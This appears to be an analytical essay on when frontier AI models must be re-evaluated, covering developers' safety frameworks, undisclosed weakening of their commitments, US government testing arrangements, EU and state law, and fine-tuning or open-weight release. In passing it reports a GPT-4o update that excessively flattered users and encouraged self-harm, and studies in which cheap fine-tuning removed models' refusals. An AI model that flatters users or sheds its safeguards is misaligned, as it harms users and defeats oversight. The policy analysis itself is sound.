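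A footnote narrows the last example. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below "High" and then distils it, fine-tunes it or quantises it (stores its weights at lower precision), the result "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its ability has risen significantly. So the old reports may lapse if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, but the old finding normally stands if OpenAI fine-tunes the model itself. This is partly reasonable, because OpenAI knows what data it used and a customer might use anything. However, OpenAI's own later training is deliberately intended to make its models better.

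The exception is also circular. Staff can discover an unexpected gain only by measuring it, but the framework requires the automated tests only for models it already covers, so someone has to suspect the gain first. The Safety Advisory Group settles uncertain cases, but a case reaches the group only if someone has doubts about it.

In May 2026 OpenAI partly closed this gap with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" conduct lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. This wording permits the checks but does not require them.

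OpenAI's definition works best for changes large enough to come with a product launch. Suppose the invented Orrin Labs had adopted it word for word. Its fine-tuning service matches one of the listed examples exactly. Its 2,000-step agent would count as a major new feature, and perhaps also as an agentic system that advances the frontier. But the list doesn't mention the loosened biology classifier, so an engineer would have to recognise that changing one number from 0.3 to 0.6 is a significant change in deployment conditions. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing, but by then the weaker classifier would have been running for some time.

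### From fixed numbers to judgement

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would evaluate its models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. The 2025 version sets no compute or calendar trigger for tests, and its twelve-item change log does not list the removal of the compute trigger.

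Anthropic had a similar rule. Up to version 2.2 of its policy, a model needed a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic counted those gains in months because, it acknowledged, it could not measure them directly. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed in 2024 to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. The company replaced that rule in July 2026.

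| What has changed | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | OpenAI 2023: more than 2×. Anthropic up to 2.2: 4× or more | OpenAI 2025: no number. Anthropic 3.0: 4× trigger dropped |
| Time | Anthropic up to 2.2: six months of accumulated gains | Anthropic 3.0: a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI 2026: a decision every six months on whether to update its report on a model |
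| Gains from later training | OpenAI 2023: any non-trivial change in ability. Anthropic up to 2.2: counted in months | OpenAI 2025: "unexpectedly significant" gains. OpenAI 2026: a material change in ability through further training |
| New agentic systems | OpenAI 2023: no separate trigger | OpenAI 2025: agents that substantially advance the frontier, including internal ones |
| Deployment conditions | OpenAI 2023: no separate trigger | OpenAI 2025: fine-tuning access, released weights or major features, if the old reports no longer apply |
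| Evidence about safeguards | Google DeepMind 2.0: testers' attacks "will" lead to an updated safety case | Google DeepMind 3.0: safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

The later rules cover more kinds of change than the earlier ones. In 2023, OpenAI had not written down that a new agent or a fine-tuning service could call for re-testing. But the later rules depend on words such as "significant", "material" and "reasonably", and the developer decides what those words mean in each case. Nobody outside the company can check whether a gain was unexpected, whereas an outsider who knew the compute figures could have checked whether OpenAI had kept to its 2023 trigger.

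Anthropic made this change in stages. In September 2023 it committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models became too capable for its safety procedures. In October 2024 it softened this to a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, removed the fourfold trigger and introduced the periodic Risk Reports. Anthropic released four more versions by July. The first changed which internal models a Risk Report covers and how Anthropic uses its staff's comments on the reports.

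The old rule required an assessment when the model changed, whereas Risk Reports follow a schedule. A schedule catches slow gains from better prompts and scaffolds, which a measure of training compute would miss. It works less well when models change quickly, because people may still be relying on a report that is five months old and several updates behind. Zhu classes the replacement as a weakening. This is debatable on timing alone, since both rules allow at most six months between assessments. However, Anthropic gave up the compute clause, which protected against a sudden jump between two scheduled dates.

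OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on a model. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exemption saves staff from revising a report that a new one will soon replace, but customers may keep using the older model after its successor arrives.

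### How three small updates escape a fourfold trigger

A trigger stated as a ratio works only if the developer compares the new model with the right earlier one. Suppose Orrin has fully tested Tamarin-2 and adopts a fourfold trigger. It then issues three updates, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the version before.

| Version | Compared with the previous version | Compared with Tamarin-2 |
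|---|---|---|
| First update | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| Second update | 1.8× | 3.24× |
| Third update | 1.8× | 5.83× |

If Orrin compares each update with its predecessor, no update reaches the re-testing trigger. After ten such updates, the model would have about 357 times the effective compute of Tamarin-2 without a new test. If Orrin compares each update with Tamarin-2, the third reaches 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 5.8 times its effective compute and has to go back to the evaluators. The baseline must therefore be the last fully tested model. A quick automated check must not reset it, because if the second update became the baseline after such a check, the third would again count as only a 1.8-fold increase.

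In general, updates that each multiply effective compute by g reach a trigger k at the smallest whole number n for which

> gⁿ ≥ k

With g = 1.8, a fourfold trigger takes three updates and OpenAI's old twofold trigger takes two.

Even measured from the correct baseline, the finished third update overshoots the threshold, with 5.8 times the baseline's effective compute rather than four. It crossed the threshold during training, when it had about 1.23 times the effective compute of the second update (4 ÷ 3.24). Orrin can save a checkpoint at that moment and test it, which is an advantage developers have over anyone who sees only finished models.

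Gains in test scores add up in the same way. Tamarin-2 solved 31% of the hacking tasks, and Orrin's indicative threshold was 50%. If each update adds seven points, the score rises to 38%, then 45%, then 52%. Each gain is smaller than even the narrower safety margin of 11 points, but the third update takes the score over the threshold.

Read strictly, OpenAI's footnote on distilled and fine-tuned models implies the right baseline, which is a model that OpenAI has assessed. The exemption covers models derived from one that OpenAI "previously determined" to be below "High", so a model derived from an unassessed derivative doesn't qualify.

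### How outsiders graded the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of which have counterparts in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a practice it did not mention and 100% if it committed the company to the practice in exemplary detail. Firm wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers made the first judgements, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

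| | Overall | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of the 12 | 18% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Two of these columns are relevant to re-testing. Risk analysis includes the thresholds, which SaferAI wants developers to set with safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Risk treatment includes checking over time that protections still work, since a better scaffold may require new protections even when the model has not changed. No company passed 50% in any column. In governance, the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, although Anthropic earned 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit.

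The grades measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. A careful developer with a terse framework would score badly. A developer can also promise more than it does. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cybersecurity, and the final framework of August 2025 omitted the thresholds.

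SaferAI deliberately set a high standard and accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's grade is for version 2.2, so it doesn't reflect the move to Risk Reports. The most useful figure is probably the 54% in the bottom row, which a company could reach by copying the best commitment any competitor had already made on each criterion. This makes it harder to argue that stronger commitments are impractical.

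### What developers disclose when they revise

Developers who write their own rules can also change them, and the public then depends on the developer to explain what changed. In September 2026, Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how well developers do this. Zhu started with 43 public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, the people responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the company would disclose, or the consequence of a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's change log or announcement would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

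Companies had published some account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Under a strict standard, 252 of these changes (64%) were undisclosed, including those where the account mentioned the general subject but not how it had changed. If such partial mentions count as disclosure, 118 (30%) were undisclosed.

For triggers and thresholds, the two figures are 60% and 18%. Developers usually tell readers that something about their triggers has changed, but often not what. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0, for example, gave the schedule for the new Risk Reports but didn't mention that the fourfold trigger had been removed. The company's account of that revision ran to more than 14,000 words but fully identified only 28 of 86 material changes. OpenAI's 2025 change log omits both the footnote on fine-tuned and distilled models and the removal of an earlier promise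 to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models.

Leaving aside new additions, Zhu counted 306 material changes across all twelve pairs, and 230 of them (75%) loosened a commitment by weakening it, removing it or moving it to another document. Under the strict standard, 70% of these loosenings were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. Under the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention the subject of a change about as often when they loosen a commitment as when they strengthen one, but they are less likely to disclose the direction of the change when they loosen it.

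There are exceptions. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta openly stated that it had changed its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu does not claim that any company meant to hide anything, and people who write a change log theme by theme may overlook individual sentences.

The figures warrant some caution because Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Two further Claude models re-coded a sample of 50. On whether a company had announced a change, their agreement with the final codes was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or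 partial, so the 64% is less certain than it looks. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. It seems safe to conclude that a reader who trusts the developer's own summary will miss the substance of roughly half the changes or more.

### The case for flexibility

Developers can reply that a loosened commitment is sometimes a better one. OpenAI's twofold trigger relied on effective compute, but improvements in reasoning then began to raise ability without much new training. Anyone still relying on the compute figure might have missed important changes. Anthropic defended version 3.0 as a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments" that are difficult but achievable in current conditions. A commitment that a company cannot keep provides no protection, because the company will rewrite it when it becomes expensive.

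These are good reasons to replace a poor trigger, but they don't show that judgement should replace it. A trigger based on test scores, such as a five-point rise since the last full evaluation, would have responded to the gains in reasoning. The critique of OpenAI's 2025 revision suggests another repair, adding to each result a conservative estimate of the gain from better elicitation. OpenAI's framework that year had no such margin. By May 2026 OpenAI wrote of "appropriate safety margins", such as treating a model as over a threshold when OpenAI cannot rule that out, but it did not say how large a margin should be.

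Flexibility also lets developers postpone the hardest rules. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a "Critical" model would need. It promised to halt development at that level until it had, and expected to update the framework before any model got there. In September 2026 it designated Astra as "Critical" and set out safeguards for that level in the same announcement. It had announced a rewrite of the framework by then, but the April 2025 version was still in use. Nobody in 2023 could have written detailed rules for such a model. But OpenAI was setting the standard when it already had a finished product to be judged by it, which is when commercial pressure on the people drafting the rules is strongest.

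None of this justifies undisclosed changes. A developer can revise its framework every month and still publish a redline (a copy with every edit marked) for each revision. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions since 2025, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose summaries left two unclear or unmentioned. A redline takes almost no effort to produce and leaves the developer free to change its mind.

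Competition is harder to deal with because no developer can remove its influence by improving its own rules. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In both frameworks, the conditions for release depend partly on what other companies do.

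## The view that public authorities should set the conditions

A government can hold every developer to the same condition, which no developer can do by improving its own rules. If the law required specific protections for any model above a set level of hacking ability, a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one. The clauses that tie OpenAI's and Anthropic's caution to their rivals' behaviour would then have little purpose.

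The case for public clearance also rests on who bears the risk. A developer earns money from a release but pays for only a small part of the damage if a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital. In the notation of the clearance sentence, the developer chooses θ, the highest acceptable risk, while other people bear most of the risk R. Even an honest developer with excellent tests could choose a θ that those people would refuse. Better testing doesn't solve this problem, because tests measure R but don't determine what θ should be.

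Governments also know things about threats that developers can't find out. Orrin's evaluators can establish that Tamarin-2 solves 31% of their hacking tasks, but not whether a hostile intelligence service already has staff who can do the other 69%, or which power companies run software with the relevant flaws. An intelligence agency may know both. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that evaluators could match a hostile state in thinking up routes to harm, and an agency that studies such states probably has the best chance of doing so.

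Other industries offer precedents. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* names drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting, where governments use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and journalists can later examine. Drug approval is close to a conditional clearance. The regulator approves a particular formula for a stated use, and the manufacturer has to seek approval again to change the formula or the use.

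However, AI developers change their products far more often than drug companies do, and regulators have no settled test to apply. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the report, says there is no standard equivalent for AI agents, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes made along the way.

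### Testing by agreement

The US government tested models under agreements with developers well before it tried anything like clearance. The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Access after release matters for conditional clearance because evaluators who see a model only before release can't check whether the conditions still hold.

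In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements to match the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Its work covered cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

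These agreements let the government test a model but leave the release decision with the developer. They are also fragile, because as of May CAISI had no permanent legal standing and bills to give it one had not passed. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public disclosure of the tests, so outsiders could not learn which version CAISI had examined or what it had found.

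### Executive Order 14409

In the spring of 2026 the White House considered going further. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes an earlier draft that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing before release. The White House never published that draft, so accounts of it depend on press reports. CBS News reported that President Trump postponed signing because he disliked parts of it and thought it would get in the way of the American lead over China.

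The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is much milder. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified benchmarking process that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

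The other is a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who receive early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

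The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If Orrin planned to give a covered model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government's access would begin at the end of January at the earliest. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the two releases.

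Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under a later clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer can therefore stay out of the framework without violating the order, but one that takes part cannot use the order to demand a decision by a certain date or to appeal a designation.

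The order covers little of what the seven fields of a clearance record call for. Its threat H is limited to cyber operations, so Tamarin-2's high biology score would be irrelevant. It sets a capability threshold but no limit on the risk that remains once safeguards are running. It does not mention fine-tuning, new tools or later versions of a model, and it sets no expiry date for a determination. The agencies must "maintain" the benchmarking process, but the order does not require them to re-examine a model, or require the framework to include such a rule, though the framework could add one.

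The Congressional Research Service points to other gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. The government's own systems would also hold sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities, which would make those systems an attractive target.

### One agency as author and judge of the standard

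In the order, "such a determination" by the NSA director could mean the verdict on a particular model, the threshold itself, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one agency would then set the standard and apply it with no outside expert able to catch errors. If the NSA chose a poor benchmark, its own tests would keep confirming the result.

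The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already hold security clearances and don't depend on AI developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, because the order gives no way to tell who qualifies.

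This remedy is a sensible reply to the objection that secrecy and outside review are incompatible, because it keeps the benchmarks classified. But the centres, though independent of developers, would work under contract to the Defense Department, the NSA's parent. The UK AI Security Institute also estimates that expert attacks can take several weeks, which would leave little of a 30-day window for a second opinion. The federation accepts that an extra assessor adds time and cost, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities.

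It makes sense to keep the test tasks secret, because developers could train on published ones. But the NSA could announce which version it had tested, with which kinds of tools, and what would make it reconsider its decision, without revealing the tasks.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public before the framework existed. OpenAI announced three models on 26 June 2026, of which Sol was the strongest. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent the government the customers' names and received comments on them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were roughly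 20 approved customers and that OpenAI had not publicly named any of them.

OpenAI expected to add customers the following week and to open the models to everyone within weeks. It also planned two more weeks of attack testing by humans before the full launch. GPT-5.6 went public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

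The table sets what the June reports say about the government's approval beside what OpenAI said on its own account.

| Field | The government's approval | OpenAI's own statements |
|---|---|---|
| M: version | The new models, by name | Sol, with two cheaper models, Terra and Luna |
| U: users | About 20 customers, unnamed | Trusted partners, with more to follow |
| A: access | A limited preview | The same |
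| S: safeguards | Not stated | A larger model reviews riskier conversations and can withhold an answer |
| T: scaffold | Not stated | Modes for longer reasoning and for coordinating agents; possible unforeseen risks in combination with other tools |
| H: threats | Cybersecurity, in general terms | Sol is below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity |
| D: date | Not stated | Wider availability "in the coming weeks" |

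The approval was therefore mainly a decision about users. It contained no published finding that GPT-5.6 was safe and no public threshold that the model had passed. OpenAI itself made the "Critical" judgement. In the company's tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one.

This may have been enough for the first stage. Limiting a model to 20 known organisations reduces the risk of misuse whatever the model can do, so the restriction needs little evidence. But on 9 July U grew from a short list to the general public, and only evidence about the model, its safeguards and the tools around it could support that change. The public record doesn't show which results, if any, the government found persuasive, or whether officials formally approved the wider release.

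OpenAI accepted the arrangement, describing the preview as a short-term step towards wider availability, but said that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. It objected to officials vetting customers, not to government involvement in general. The company was helping the administration to develop a "repeatable process for future model releases", and it later asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A repeatable process with stated criteria would address much of its complaint, since a developer could find out in advance what it had to show.

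Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who received the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, called it an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics fear that officials could use such a system to favour some companies and punish others, which would have no way to appeal.

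The administration's supporters can answer that OpenAI consented, and that a company needs no statute to delay its own product. But OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse, because earlier that month the Commerce Department had used export controls to make a competitor, Anthropic, withdraw two models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. Supporters can also answer that waiting for Congress would have meant releasing a strong hacking tool with no public check. This argument is better, but it justifies an improvised decision in June more easily than it justifies the lack of a public explanation afterwards.

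### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the June order doesn't require the government to. CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

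Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the framework would mirror the reviews already under way. If so, the framework formalises something like the GPT-5.6 arrangement. Outsiders can't check this, and they don't know whether the framework addresses updated models or whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules can't govern such an important technology. A day earlier, Constantin (2026) had argued in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that classified benchmarks and undisclosed thresholds could together amount to a gate in practice, whatever the order says about licensing. Secrecy also raises a concern about competition, because a small developer that officials never briefed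 has to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* warned that Washington might be deciding who gets a head start. This weakens the claim that public authorities treat all developers alike, since developers that don't know the conditions are at a disadvantage to those that do.

### Autumn 2026

The bodies and promises the administration added in the autumn did not amount to a public clearance procedure. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on what he called "tremendous self-policing". Days later, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), he put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that was to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. On 9 October the task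 force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

In October, the administration also dropped its request that American developers not give the UK AI Security Institute new models before release, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A second government's tests would be useful, particularly if the first government doesn't publish its own.

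The American testing centre has lost much of its standing. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. One director served only days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

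In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two anonymous former officials. Some critics worry that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money. Both could happen, but a better-funded centre that can't publish its findings would be of little use to anyone outside the government who wants to know whether a clearance holds.

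This is the main practical difficulty for the view that public authorities should set the conditions. The argument from incentives depends on officials having less interest in a release than developers do. But an administration that wants to stay ahead of China has a strong interest in releases, and one in a dispute with a company has an interest in blocking that company's releases. A public authority is a better judge than a developer only if law, secure funding and published reasons protect it from such pressures, and in 2026 the American authorities had little protection of any of these kinds.

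At a meeting on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards. These steps may improve the developers' own clearances. But because the developers choose and pay the auditors, the accord moves the American system back towards self-regulation.

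### What counts as a change in European and state law

Legislators in Europe, California and New York have addressed what a developer must do after it changes a model, a question the June order leaves out. They require a developer to set out its reasoning, and to do so again after certain changes, but none of them makes it wait for a permit.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This requirement is much closer to a conditional clearance than anything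 in the American order.

Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to more tools, more computation at the time of use, integration into new systems, and serious incidents. Progress in evaluation methods can also require an update, even if the developer has changed nothing. A developer that deliberately makes a change must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. It must also send an update on its most capable models every six months, with the exemptions that OpenAI has adopted in its own framework.

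One exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on lightweight benchmarks, and have no known difference in design, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. For models assessed under the Code, this requirement prevents gradual drift through a series of updates that are each compared only with the previous one. The allowance for older models is harder to defend because they may never have had a comparable assessment.

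Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so a customer who used it to remove a model's refusals would stay far below the threshold. The amount of computation is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

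California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The statute doesn't give a number or a test for "substantially modified", but it requires these large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies.

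The law lets the developer set the trigger but makes it public and binding. A large developer must comply with its own framework and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It must also publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. This addresses part of what Zhu found, although a justification written in general terms could still leave individual changes unexplained.

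The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required test procedures to address whether someone could modify the model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software. Such changes would alter fields M and T of a clearance record. Amendments agreed with the governor made the act less strict and brought it close to California's approach of published frameworks and reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

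Orrin's three changes show how differently these rules work. The table assumes that Tamarin-2 is large enough for each of them to apply.

| Orrin's change | Executive Order 14409 | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers may fine-tune the model | No provision | New assessment first, if the service materially undermines the case for acceptable risk | Depends on how Orrin defines "substantially modified" |
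| A 2,000-step agent on the same weights | No provision | Very likely a new assessment first, because of the added tools and computation | Doubtful, since the model itself is unchanged |
| A looser biology classifier | No provision; covers cyber capabilities only | New assessment first, if Orrin recognises that its case depended on the classifier | Probably no new report |

The European rule covers the widest range of changes because its test is whether the old argument still holds, whatever part of the system has changed. It still depends on Orrin noticing that a change affects the argument. The engineer who loosens the classifier has to know that the argument in the Model Report relied on the stricter setting.

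In California, the looser classifier could still put Orrin in breach if Orrin had promised in its published framework to block 95% of harmful requests. If it had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the same change would probably be lawful. A statute that holds developers to whatever they write therefore gives them a reason to promise less, unless the statute also specifies what a framework must contain, in enough detail to test.

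## Whether fine-tuning or open weights void a test result

If a hypothetical developer, Orrin Labs, opens a fine-tuning service, its customers will run weights that no evaluator has tested. Some researchers conclude that a result obtained without fine-tuning is weak evidence once users can fine-tune the model. OpenAI replied, at least for its own open model, that a developer can first fine-tune a version toward the worst outcome an attacker might want, and clear the original for release if even that version stays below the threshold.

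Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which exposes abilities it already has, or it can teach the model something new. Evaluators can allow for lost refusals by testing a low-refusal variant, as Orrin did with Tamarin-2. New abilities are harder to allow for, because they have to guess what later users will teach the model.

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several studies in which a little further training undid a model's safety training, in one case on a large open model for less than $200 of computing. Harmless training data sometimes weakened refusals too, and Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, add that accumulated experience can do the same in systems that modify themselves. Another team removed a closed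 model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A refusal rate measured before fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence about the model afterwards, and the current disagreement is over whether fine-tuning also voids tests of ability.

### What each level of access requires

The evidence a developer needs depends on what it lets users do with the model.

| Access | Evidence that supports a clearance | If the clearance proves wrong |
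|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | Attack prompts, with the best tools users can have, fail to produce the dangerous result | The developer can patch the model or take it offline |
| Monitored fine-tuning service | Copies trained on the kinds of data customers upload, some of it harmful, fail too, and the filters still work on those copies | The developer can close the service and delete the trained copies |
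| Open weights | Copies trained by the strongest plausible attacker fail with every outside safeguard removed | The developer can stop distributing the model but cannot recall it |

In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data, and the developer trains and hosts the model. *Surgery* (2026) concludes that the developer therefore bears the whole responsibility for safety. The developer can see the data but may not be able to pick out the harmful part. Both *Surgery* and *Antibody* (2026) model a customer's data as a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, and *Surgery* assumes that nobody can separate them. Some customers won't know that their data contains harmful examples. Evaluators have to submit such mixtures themselves and test the resulting models.

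Open weights have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, so the developer can't correct a mistake after release. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases.

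Publishing the weights changes nearly every field of a clearance record. U becomes everyone, T becomes any scaffold anyone ever writes, and S shrinks to whatever training built into the weights. D disappears, because people can use their copies indefinitely. Orrin could not publish Tamarin-2 on the existing evidence, because the biology clearance depends on a classifier and account checks that a downloader would not run.

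Microsoft and NVIDIA take the same view of outside safeguards in a joint paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Once the weights are released, protections run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". They also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks, so a business that checks only whether its copy still does the job would miss the damage. They advise businesses to use cryptographic signatures to confirm that a file is the one the developer published. This check protects field M, because the developer's test results describe only that file.

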